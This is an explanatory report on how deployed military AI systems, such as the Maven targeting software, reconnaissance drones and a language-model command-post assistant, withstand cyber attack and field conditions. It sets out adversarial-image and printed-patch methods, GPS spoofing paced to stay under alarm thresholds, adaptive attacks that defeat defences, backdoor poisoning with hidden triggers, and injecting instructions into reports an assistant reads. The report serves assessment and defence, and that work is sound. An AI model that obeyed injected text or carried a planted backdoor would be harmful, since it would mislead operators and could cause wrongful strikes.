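# Robustness of deployed AI systems to cyber attack and field conditions, and the assurance gap for military use

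## What it means for a deployed AI system to be robust, resilient and assured

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with its sensors, software, computer, network links and operators, in use outside the laboratory. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, sort intelligence reports and help plan strikes. An adversary can make a system fail by attacking its inputs, training data, software or instructions. It can also fail without an attack when field conditions, such as a dusty lens, a small computer or a broken radio link, differ from those engineers built it for. The assurance gap is the difference between how much a military relies on these systems and how much evidence it has that they will keep working under attack and in field conditions.

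### Maven and the war with Iran

The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for targeting and command. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that in 2024 drew on 179 data sources for US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on the screen, where a user can also compare the available aircraft and order a strike. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The smaller staff is the system's attraction, but it also leaves fewer people to catch a mistake. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel used Maven, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use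 Maven Smart System*.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. The strongest claim about what followed is that a chatbot chose the targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), citing the Washington Post, wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours".

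The figure of more than 1,000 targets and the accounts of Claude's role come from different sources. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) took the figure from US military fact sheets and statements. It is a count of the targets that bombers, fighters and other weapons hit, and it doesn't show how many of them an AI system had proposed. The Post passage in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) credits "AI tools" in general with helping to pick targets. Defense One itself concluded that Claude "appears to be an add-on", since Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate language models, and that Claude helps other modules work together without recommending targets directly. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source with direct knowledge of Claude's military uses said its main task was sifting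 and summarising intelligence reports, with people still driving the targeting.

Officials have confirmed the scale of Maven's use but given few details about how it was used. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with a part in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. A spokesperson adds that it can draft summaries and possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. A later sworn statement from Stanley made it less clear whose language models Maven used. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley said Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours and praised the efficiency that a Grok model made possible, whereas CSIS named Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language models up to that spring.

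The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline. Maven, which has many AI components, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, and a language model probably helped staff get through the reading. This is still heavy reliance, because a summary that omits an important line can affect a strike.

The Iran war offers some evidence on this worry. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the AI-supported systems largely did their tasks as programmed, and that the humans may have been the ones who could not keep up. Thousands of strikes are serious evidence about ordinary performance, but they are evidence about resilience to attack only to the extent that Iran tried to interfere with the software, and a military at war has little reason to publish information about such attempts.

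### Two example systems

A small drone that finds vehicles is one example of a deployed AI system. Its camera turns light into a grid of numbers, and onboard software rescales each frame to the size the model expects. A neural network trained on labelled pictures then outputs boxes around likely vehicles, each with a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box below a threshold, say 0.6, and links the rest from frame to frame into tracks. A radio sends the tracks and some video to an operator, who confirms or rejects each track. If the operator confirms it, the drone follows the vehicle or another weapon strikes it. The computing happens on the drone rather than in a data centre, which engineers call computing at the edge.

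Something can go wrong at every step. An attacker can alter the scene by draping or painting the vehicle, tamper with the training pictures or the model file months beforehand, or jam the radio. Weather and wear can cause problems at the same steps. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, lists rain, fog, dirt on sensors and even updates to sensor software among the changes that can degrade a model. Even a small loss matters if it takes a score below the threshold. If haze lowers a truck's score from 0.65 to 0.55, for example, the truck disappears from the operator's screen.

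Now take a command-post assistant built on a language model. According to CSIS's account of Palantir's documents, Maven has similar tools, which let users analyse uploaded files and set up interactive assistants with their own software tools. An officer types a question about movements near a bridge. A search component pulls relevant reports from a database, and the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the question and the text of the reports into one long input. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call. This is a line in a fixed format that other software executes, for example to query a map or add an entry to a draft target list. The software appends the result to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the officer gets an answer.

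The joining step is the weak point. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the security problems of language-model software to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Anyone who can get a sentence into a report may therefore be able to steer the assistant. A system like Maven takes in many kinds of data. These include radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and possibly social media, according to Defense One.

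Errors in the underlying data can also cause harm without any enemy interference. On the war's first day, a US missile killed at least 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. Defense One reports that, according to the preliminary Pentagon investigation, the building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change. CBS News could not establish whether Claude played any part. Even an AI assistant that summarised such an outdated record accurately would have passed on the error.

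A system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can influence it or extract something from it. For ordinary software, these are mostly network connections and accounts. The drone's attack surface also includes whatever is in front of its camera, and the assistant's includes every author whose text is in the database.

### Robustness, resilience, survivability and assurance

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify the changes it covers. For a drone that searches for vehicles, let p(c) be the share it finds under condition c. The useful measure of its robustness to weather is the average of p(c), weighted by how often each condition occurs. An enemy chooses the condition, so the useful measure of robustness to attack is the lowest p(c) the enemy can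 bring about.

The two figures can differ widely. Suppose the drone detects 95 per cent of vehicles in clear air, 90 per cent in dust and 30 per cent under one type of netting. If 70 per cent of the test footage is clear, 29 per cent is dusty and 1 per cent shows the netting, the average detection rate is about 93 per cent. If an enemy learns of the weakness and puts the netting on every vehicle, the rate falls to 30 per cent.

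Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" only for withstanding attacks and leave ordinary inaccuracy out of scope. The National Academies committee uses a broader term, "AI corruption", which covers both a server break-in and heavy rain on a sensor. The broader sense suits military use better because an operator looking at an empty screen often cannot tell whether the cause is fog or a countermeasure.

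Cyber resilience is the ability to detect a cyber attack, continue the mission during it and recover from it. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a Virginia Tech-led project for the Pentagon's developmental testers, describes it as the ability to "resist, absorb, recover and/or adapt". The framework's testable requirements include detecting a drop in performance, finding the cause, responding and testing again. A drone whose detector fails under the netting is not robust to it, but may still be resilient if the software registers the drop in detections, warns the operator and switches to plain video while a ground crew prepares a fix.

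Cyber survivability is the US military testers' term for whether a system can still do its mission after a realistic cyber attack. Its chief judge is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses whether weapons work in conditions close to combat. Because the test is whether the mission succeeds, the system could pass even if attackers disabled the drone's detector completely, provided the operator found the vehicles by eye in time. A flawless detector would not help if attackers had taken over the drone's controls.

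Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use, based on stated claims, evidence and an argument that links them. A system can be robust without being assured, because assurance also depends on what people know about the system. Suppose two units have different models of drone, each tested only on clear days, and each found 95 per cent of vehicles. In blowing dust, one would do almost as well and the other would drop to 40 per cent, but nobody knows this. A commander planning for a dust storm therefore has no grounds for trusting either drone.

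To gain assurance, the first unit would have to state the claim that the drone finds at least 90 per cent of vehicles in dust, and test it by flying trials in dust. It would then have to argue that the dust and vehicles in the trials resemble those it expects to meet, and that the drones it sends out run the model it tested.

Official documents differ on whether assurance means justified confidence in a system or qualities of the system itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the National Academies, has DOT&E judge whether testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", gives "sufficient confidence" about the chance and consequences of failure. Kane and Chaudhry read a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as treating assurance as ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows law and policy. Those are mostly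 qualities of the system, which it could have even if nobody could demonstrate them.

### What attackers want and what they know

The NIST taxonomy groups attacks partly by the attacker's goal. In an integrity violation, the attacker causes a wrong output, such as the drone's software labelling a missile launcher as a lorry or the assistant's summary omitting a battalion. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts service, for example by corrupting a model until it is useless or feeding it inputs that take unusually long to process. In a privacy compromise, the attacker steals information, which can include the model's design as well as its training data. A stolen drone model could show an enemy which vehicles it recognises badly, and a compromised assistant could leak the reports it searches. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative systems, misuse, where someone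 gets round the limits the owner has placed on the model.

An attack can fit more than one category. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) lists flooding a system with false positives among attackers' aims. Each false alarm is a wrong output, and once the operator stops checking the alarms, the system's service is lost too.

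Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, its training data and its design. NIST's definition includes adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack against it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals. Some black-box attackers can query the system and study its answers. Those who cannot must develop the attack on their own model and hope it also works on the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

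Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box analysis mainly as a way to test the worst case. That worst case is realistic for military equipment. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may get the model file, and can at least test the detector on as many images as the hardware will process. Outsiders cannot query the assistant on its closed network, but if its maker sells a similar model to the public, an attacker can practise on that one.

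An attacker's knowledge of an AI system is separate from their access to it. The taxonomy lists six things an attacker might control, including the training data, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. For example, an army that knows nothing about the drone can still influence its inputs by changing how its own vehicles look.

There is a good argument for focusing on network security rather than on the AI itself. Smith and Ingram hold that for an attacker who already has access to the network, ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs. The National Academies committee likewise thought strong cyber defence was the first line against many, probably most, attacks on AI. Guarding the network works well for the model file and the training data, but it does much less for a drone's camera, which has to look at whatever the enemy puts in front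 of it, or for an assistant whose job is to take in text from outside.

### Four tests of maturity

Whether the resilience of these systems is immature depends on how maturity is defined. Four tests make the claim of immaturity specific enough to confirm or refute.

1. Researchers know the attacks. A defender cannot prepare for a kind of attack that nobody has described. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, so the literature is at least large. The National Academies committee expected attacks to multiply quickly at first and broader defences to follow, as happened with network security in the early 2000s.

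2. Defences hold against an adaptive attacker. Stopping last year's attack is a low bar. Vassilev and colleagues want the inventors of a defence to try to break it themselves, and observe that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers had not foreseen.

3. Tests reproduce field conditions. The National Academies' example is a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. A test that also leaves out the cold will not reveal the problem. The same goes for the jammed link, the tired operator and the enemy who is trying to win.

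4. The evidence applies to the version in use. Developers commonly shrink a model to fit a drone's computer by storing its numbers in 8 bits or fewer in place of 32, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that the smaller model inherits the weaknesses of the original and adds some of its own. Results for the full-size model do not settle how the small one behaves.

The fourth test already applies to Maven. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was poised to make that move after a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, then quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying that the replacement had happened with no operational impact. A smooth changeover is a sign of good engineering, but it doesn't show how the new model responds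 to hostile text in a report, and anything testers had learned about Claude on that point does not automatically carry over. Kane and Chaudhry argue that constantly changing models make "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, and the Pentagon's rule is that new frontier models go into use within 30 days of release, so the same question arises with each new model.

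## Attacks on what the system sees and senses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a person still sees a tank in the altered picture, perhaps with an odd sticker on the roof, but the detector misses the tank. Researchers have produced such failures in digital images for more than a decade. It is much less clear how well the attacks work outdoors, at a distance, against a complete military system.

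### How a small change misleads a model

Engineers train a neural network by computing a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong, and adjusting the model's internal weights to lower it. An attacker uses the same calculation but leaves the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

Write x for the picture as a list of values between 0 and 1, y for the correct answer, δ for the change and L for the loss. The attacker's problem is to

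maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

The limit ε keeps the change hard to notice. A common choice is 8/255 (about 0.03), which is eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, but a simple approximation works well. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient, meaning how fast the loss changes when value i changes. The best way to make that sum large is to push every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

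δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ).

This is the fast gradient sign method. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming the total change back to the limit.

Tiny changes to an image can fool a model because their effects add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose that changing one value by 0.03 moves the model's score by only 0.0001. If every value is changed by that amount and all the changes move the score in the same direction, it moves by about 15. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically move the score by about 0.04. Natural damage to images therefore has to be far more visible to do comparable harm.

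*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research institute TNO, tested the many-step version on military targets. The footage showed Soviet-designed tanks, guns and troop carriers, along with a pickup and an SUV, at ranges of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The researchers computed a single faint overlay, with no value changed by more than 8/255, and added it to every frame. They measured its effect on the detector's mean average precision, a standard score that drops with both missed and false detections. An overlay trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres cut that score by a median of more than 95 per cent at the other ranges. One trained on two vehicle types cut it by as much on the other seven.

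The attacker needed a full copy of the detector and a way to write into the camera's data stream. Van Lier and colleagues call this a worst case and think such an attack is generally unlikely to succeed against a military system with encryption and access controls. An attacker with that access could also simply replay old footage of an empty field.

### Making the change survive the real world

An enemy who cannot reach the data stream has to alter the scene instead, for example by putting a printed patch on a vehicle's roof. The constraint is now different. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch as much as the printer allows, but cannot touch the rest of the picture. The patch also has to work from angles and distances, and in light, that the attacker doesn't control. The usual answer is to maximise an average:

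maximise the mean of L(t(x, δ), y) over random viewing conditions t.

In a method called expectation over transformation, a computer picks a viewing angle, distance, brightness and printing error at random, renders the patch into a scene under those conditions, and uses the gradient to adjust the pattern slightly. It repeats this thousands of times. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used the method in *FlyTrap* to design an umbrella that misleads drones. They varied the camera's angle by up to 5 degrees in each direction, the umbrella's rotation by up to 20 degrees, and the brightness, contrast and colour.

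An adversarial pattern that must work in many settings is less effective in each one than a pattern made for that setting. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested printable patches on simulated overhead views, against a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background. Patches fitted separately to each of 24 frames succeeded on all 24, while a single patch that had to work for every vehicle, altitude and placement succeeded on 10.

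Distance also limits the attack. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across, and the camera averages out any detail smaller than a pixel. In the same simulation, success against that model fell from 69 per cent at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Success depends on the number of pixels on the vehicle rather than the altitude itself, so a longer lens that gave the operator more detail would also restore the detail the attack needs.

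### What happened when researchers printed them

A recent attack uses a patterned umbrella to draw in a drone that is following a person. The drone estimates distance from the height of the box its tracker draws around the person. An object of height s at distance d appears f × s/d pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, and the drone moves forward or back to keep the box's height constant. The pattern makes the tracker draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead. If the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone flies in to half its original distance.

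Xie and colleagues tested this on three consumer drones without inside knowledge of their software, flying each one ten times. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the reach of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three. It never hit the umbrella. The two lighter models, which follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight of their flights. Only one of the printed patterns worked on these products.

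These tests were unusual in this literature because they used real products in flight, so a drone's errors affected how it flew next. The conditions still favoured the attacker, because the target was a person who knew about the drone, stood close to it and pointed the umbrella at it. A truck's crew would have no such opportunity against a drone looking for the truck from several hundred metres away.

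Attacks have been less successful in trials on vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above, indoors and on a driveway. At full scale, 21 of the pairs of photographs corresponded to altitudes of about 21 to 49 metres, and the decal defeated the detector in none of them. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13 per cent, because an attack that works 13 per cent of the time would fail in all 21 trials about 5 per cent of the time.

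They also ran a control that many earlier papers left out, a decal of the same size with no optimised pattern. In simulation, this decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success against detectors. Woo and Lee (2026) report similar results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Pasting a random patch onto car roofs in their test images cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and the optimised patch cut it to 6, so most of the loss came from covering the roof rather than from the optimised pattern.

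Full-size tests are scarce because they are expensive. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in patterned matte film and photographed it outdoors from all sides, at two distances on the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The camouflage had a measurable effect, but they describe it as "significantly attenuated" compared with the digital version. They attribute this to the surroundings, the detectors' own robustness, and losses in transferring the pattern to a differently shaped car. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 scale model succeeded 66 to 73 per cent of the time against three families of AI models. The two studies used different patterns and detectors, so their results are only loosely comparable, but high success rates on scale models are weak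 evidence that camouflage will work on real cars.

The best counterexample is an older paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, in which Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on real cars and filmed them from above. According to Woo and Lee, who reprint these results, the cars were filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up, and the patches reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. The two papers therefore describe only one physical experiment. It targeted YOLOv3, a detector that was already old by then, and the attackers had a full copy of it, as an enemy with a recovered drone might.

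These trials support the claim that a printed pattern can sometimes defeat a detector at tens of metres, particularly a detector the attacker has been able to study. They are poor evidence about what would happen at a kilometre, and none of them involved a military sensor, smoke, or a vehicle manoeuvring under fire.

### Why a whole system can resist better than its model

The example drone links detections from frame to frame, so a patch that hides a vehicle in most frames may still fail. The best evidence for this comes from road cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models against published patches for hiding traffic signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 52 per cent on research models. However,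 some attacks worked every time against a particular car's sign-reading function.

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains much of the resistance. Once these cars have recognised a sign, they remember it until they have passed it, so an attack must hide the sign at every moment when the car might recognise it. If a patch works in 90 per cent of frames and the frames are independent, it will work in 20 frames in a row only 12 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

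A moving camera gives the detector more varied views of a target. In *ALLUDE* (2026), a simulation study of camouflage on cars, one texture completely defeated a detector in all nine weather conditions when the camera kept to a fixed frontal path. Neither that texture nor any of the published ones escaped detection across views from a moving camera. A drone that circles its target therefore gets some of this protection without any added defence.

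A system that remembers every detection helps an attacker who wants to create a false target, because it keeps its mistakes. A decoy with only a 5 per cent chance of fooling the detector on each independent look has a 64 per cent chance of fooling it at least once in 20 looks.

### False signals to other sensors

An enemy can deceive lidar and radar as well as cameras. A lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse's return trip. An attacker who fires a matching pulse at the receiver can create a point where there is nothing, and shifting the pulse's timing by 67 billionths of a second moves that point by 10 metres. Radar spoofing works similarly with radio waves. The attacker's equipment records the incoming pulse and sends it back with a delay or a shift in frequency, so the radar computes a false range or speed. In both cases the sensor works as designed, and the error enters before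 the AI model processes the data.

Satellite navigation is an easier target because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them out, which a later section covers. Spoofing replaces them with forged signals, so the receiver still reports a position, but the wrong one. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge than the open civilian signals that cheap drones use, but an attacker can still record and rebroadcast them.

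A careful spoofer starts with satellite signals that match the drone's true position, then slowly shifts the reported position away from it. The usual defence predicts the next position from the drone's motion sensors and raises an alarm if the satellite fix differs from the prediction by too much. If the alarm threshold is 9 metres, a sudden jump of 60 metres would trigger it at once. A drift of half a metre per second covers the same distance in two minutes, and if the software corrects its own estimate towards each false fix, the gap between prediction and fix may never reach 9 metres.

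*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) measures this problem for a drone with a learned navigator. Its search algorithm looked for false satellite signals that would harm the flight while setting off few alarms. The best detectors caught one attack, a wave-like error tuned for maximum damage, in nearly every episode. Another attack, which added an offset to the signal, raised an alarm in only about 30 to 40 per cent of episodes. An attack that raises fewer alarms may also do less harm, so the alarm rate alone doesn't show which attack is worse, but an enemy can choose whichever one suits the mission.

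Combining sensors fixes some failures, because paint that confuses a camera leaves a radar echo unchanged. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examined a printable patch on the hull of an uncrewed boat. When the attacker had full knowledge of the camera's detector, the patch hid the boat from a small model in 6 of 33 images and from a larger one in 8 of 35. It never made the software label the boat as something harmless. Each missed boat would still leave a radar track with no matching camera detection, which a simple cross-check could flag. The study assumed such a check but did not build one.

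An operator who gets a mismatch warning knows that the sensors disagree, but not whether the cause is an attack or glare or spray, which also raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

The rule for combining sensors also affects how many targets a system misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose the camera misses 20 per cent of targets and the radar independently misses 10 per cent. If either sensor is enough to report a target, the system misses only 2 per cent but reports the false alarms of both. If both must agree, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses 28 per cent. An attacker can exploit the first rule by adding false echoes and the second by blinding a single sensor.

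An enemy can also attack the assumption that sensors fail independently. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues designed a 3D-printed object whose shape hid it from both the camera and the lidar of a driving system. Military camouflage makers have long sold nets that work across several bands, including thermal and radar. A second sensor makes an attack harder to the extent that one physical trick cannot fool both sensors.

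### Training on attacks, and why defences fell

The most dependable way to harden a model itself is adversarial training. For each batch of training pictures, the developer first runs the attack against the current model and then trains on the altered pictures with the correct labels. In symbols, the weights w solve

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; w) ].

Training a model against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting model usually does somewhat worse on ordinary pictures, and it is best protected against the kind of change it trained on. Training against faint overlays, for example, does little to prepare a model for a bright patch on a roof.

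Many defences that need less computation looked as good or better until they faced an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before the image reaches the model. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient stalls and the defence appears to work. The attacker can then compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the rounding, and the attack succeeds. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on some version of this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues got round all thirteen defences they tried.

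The umbrella study found the same pattern in defences that check for consistency over time. One such defence, PercepGuard, checks the tracker's last ten boxes and raises an alarm if they don't change as boxes around a pedestrian would. It flagged 60.7 per cent of the original attacks. Xie and colleagues then modified the attack to keep the false box human-shaped, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8 per cent with little loss of attack strength.

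Another defence, VOGUES, which compares the tracker with a separate detector and a model of human posture, appeared to do better, still flagging 52 per cent of the adapted attacks. But it also flagged 66 per cent of cases with an ordinary umbrella, so an operator could not have used its alarms to distinguish an attack from a harmless umbrella. All these tests used recorded video and gave the attacker full knowledge of the tracker. Adapting an attack to a commercial drone would be harder.

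### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing breaks the cycle of defence and attack by proving a limit on how much a small change to a picture can affect the result. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Changing the original picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so only a limited share of the answers can change.

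Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The guarantee covers every attack within that size, including those nobody has invented. In practice the software estimates p from samples, so it holds with a stated statistical confidence.

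With noise of 0.5 and a winning label with probability 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A patch on 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 colour picture covers about 7,526 values. If it changes each by 0.5, the size of the total change is √(7,526 × 0.25), or about 43, which is 37 times the certified radius. A change of 0.5 to each value stays within the guarantee only if the patch touches five values or fewer, which is less than two full pixels. Even the faint 8/255 overlay, spread across the whole picture, has a size of about 12, which also exceeds the radius.

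More noise would enlarge the radius but obscure the image. The method also takes a lot of computing, since a drone that checks 1,000 noisy copies of each frame at 30 frames per second has to run its model 30,000 times a second.

Defences have improved within these limits. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy against changes of size up to 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised that to 71 per cent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by first cleaning up the noisy copies with an image-generating model. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent, without a guarantee, under a strong standard attack on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 test, with changes limited to 8/255. The same model scored above 90 per cent on untouched pictures. The best results in 2026 are at least this good,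 but in these benchmarks a model has to name the one object in a picture, which is easier than finding every vehicle in a field.

Proving robustness to patches requires a different method. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang and colleagues, 2022) moves a blank mask across the picture so that at some position it covers the whole patch and leaves the model only clean pixels. By comparing the model's predictions under different masks, it certified 62 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, wherever the attacker puts it. A roof decal seen from a drone covers much less than 2 per cent of the frame, but it can cover a large part of the vehicle, so a mask that hides the decal may also hide most of the vehicle.

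There is less evidence for the tasks that matter here. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence or adversarial training designed for single-object trackers. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a robust training method for detecting cars from the air. In the examples it shows, each defence faced a patch designed against it. The other defences missed the cars, while ARMOR detected them with an average confidence of 0.62, above the threshold of 0.50. The test set was 63 images of one side street. These results are promising, but aerial detection in 2026 still lacks mature defences against an adaptive attacker.

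### Would an enemy bother?

The main objection to this line of research is that an enemy has simpler options. A camouflage net needs no copy of the detector, keeps working after a software update, and hides a vehicle from people as well as from models. A wooden or inflatable decoy can draw a real missile. A jammer can cut a drone's link, which requires no gradient computation. Smith and Ingram add that academic attacks often ignore operational constraints and may fail in real situations. The printed-patch trials mostly support the sceptics.

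Some defence researchers disagree. Den Hollander (2020) studied patches laid on large military assets and found that a patch covering only a small part of an object could prevent automatic detection of the whole object. He called patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. Unlike a draped net, such a patch leaves a crew free to drive and fire. *Generating Adversarial Patches for Physical Camouflage* (2025), a review from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, also presents patches as a promising way to protect equipment from AI-driven targeting. The cost argument also weakens with scale, because the main expense is obtaining and studying the detector. An army that has done this once can print the same pattern for every truck it owns.

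The National Academies committee counts camouflage, concealment and deception among the physical attacks on an AI system because they change what the model takes in, so nets and optimised patches partly overlap as threats. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested detection of military vehicles under foliage, standard netting and nets that work in several wavelength bands. In its close-up, ground-level photographs, the vehicles were generally still easy to see, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. Even without an optimised patch, ordinary netting can therefore disrupt a system that must distinguish one army's howitzers from another's.

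An enemy can also optimise cheap methods such as netting and paint. With a captured drone, a unit could photograph a truck under twenty arrangements of the two and keep the one the detector handles worst, without needing the model's gradients. Shrestha and colleagues found a hint that such choices matter. Three sets of printable colours, matched in number, lightness and saturation but different in hue, produced attack success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent against the same model.

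The sceptics are probably right that drones will meet nets, decoys and jammers more often than optimised attacks, so a test programme with a limited budget should start with those. Optimised attacks are still useful in testing because they give an estimate of how badly the detector can fail. The difference between that estimate and the result under ordinary netting is what an enemy could gain by studying the system. Estimating this difference for a fielded weapon would take trials with military sensors at combat ranges, the sort of work that the US research agency DARPA set up its SABER programme to do.

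## Tampering with training data, model files and host software

An attacker who alters a detector before it reaches the field needs to succeed only once, whereas camouflage has to fool the detector every time a vehicle comes into view. Every drone that carries the altered copy then has the same weakness. Unlike camouflage, this kind of attack requires a way into a supplier, a public website or a military network.

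The table follows a model from data collection to the fielded computer, using the drone and the command-post assistant as examples.

| Step | What an attacker can change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Web pages, public image sets, archived footage | The model learns a false association |
| Labelling | A contractor's labels | The drone reports missile launchers as lorries |
| Choosing a base model | A pre-trained model in a public repository | The new model inherits a hidden behaviour |
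| Fine-tuning for the task | The small specialist data set, the training software | The assistant misbehaves on a chosen phrase |
| Compressing for the edge | The conversion software, or weights that change behaviour when rounded | The small model fails where the large one passed |
| Packaging and updating | The model file, a software library | Loading the file runs the attacker's program |
| Running | The server program, the operating system, links to other equipment | Wrong outputs, stolen weights, a dead system |

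### How a backdoor gets into a model

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data. The crudest method is to change the labels. If an insider labels many of an army's pictures of launchers as lorries, the model gets worse at recognising launchers, and a test on correctly labelled pictures will probably reveal the damage.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds training examples that pair a rare signal, the trigger, with a wrong answer. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 case in which Gu and colleagues taught a model to read a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. The model still read stop signs without the square correctly. For the drone, an attacker might add a few hundred pictures of trucks with two white stripes across the roof and leave out the boxes that mark them as vehicles. The detector would learn to ignore striped trucks while still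 finding other trucks.

Training looks for the weights w that minimise

[ sum of L(x, y; w) over clean examples ] + [ sum of L(x + t, y′; w) over poisoned examples ],

where L is the loss, t is the trigger and y′ is the answer the attacker wants. The two sums barely compete. No clean example contains the trigger, so the model can learn the attacker's rule without getting worse at anything else. More clean pictures of trucks don't correct the rule either, unless some of them show striped trucks with the right label.

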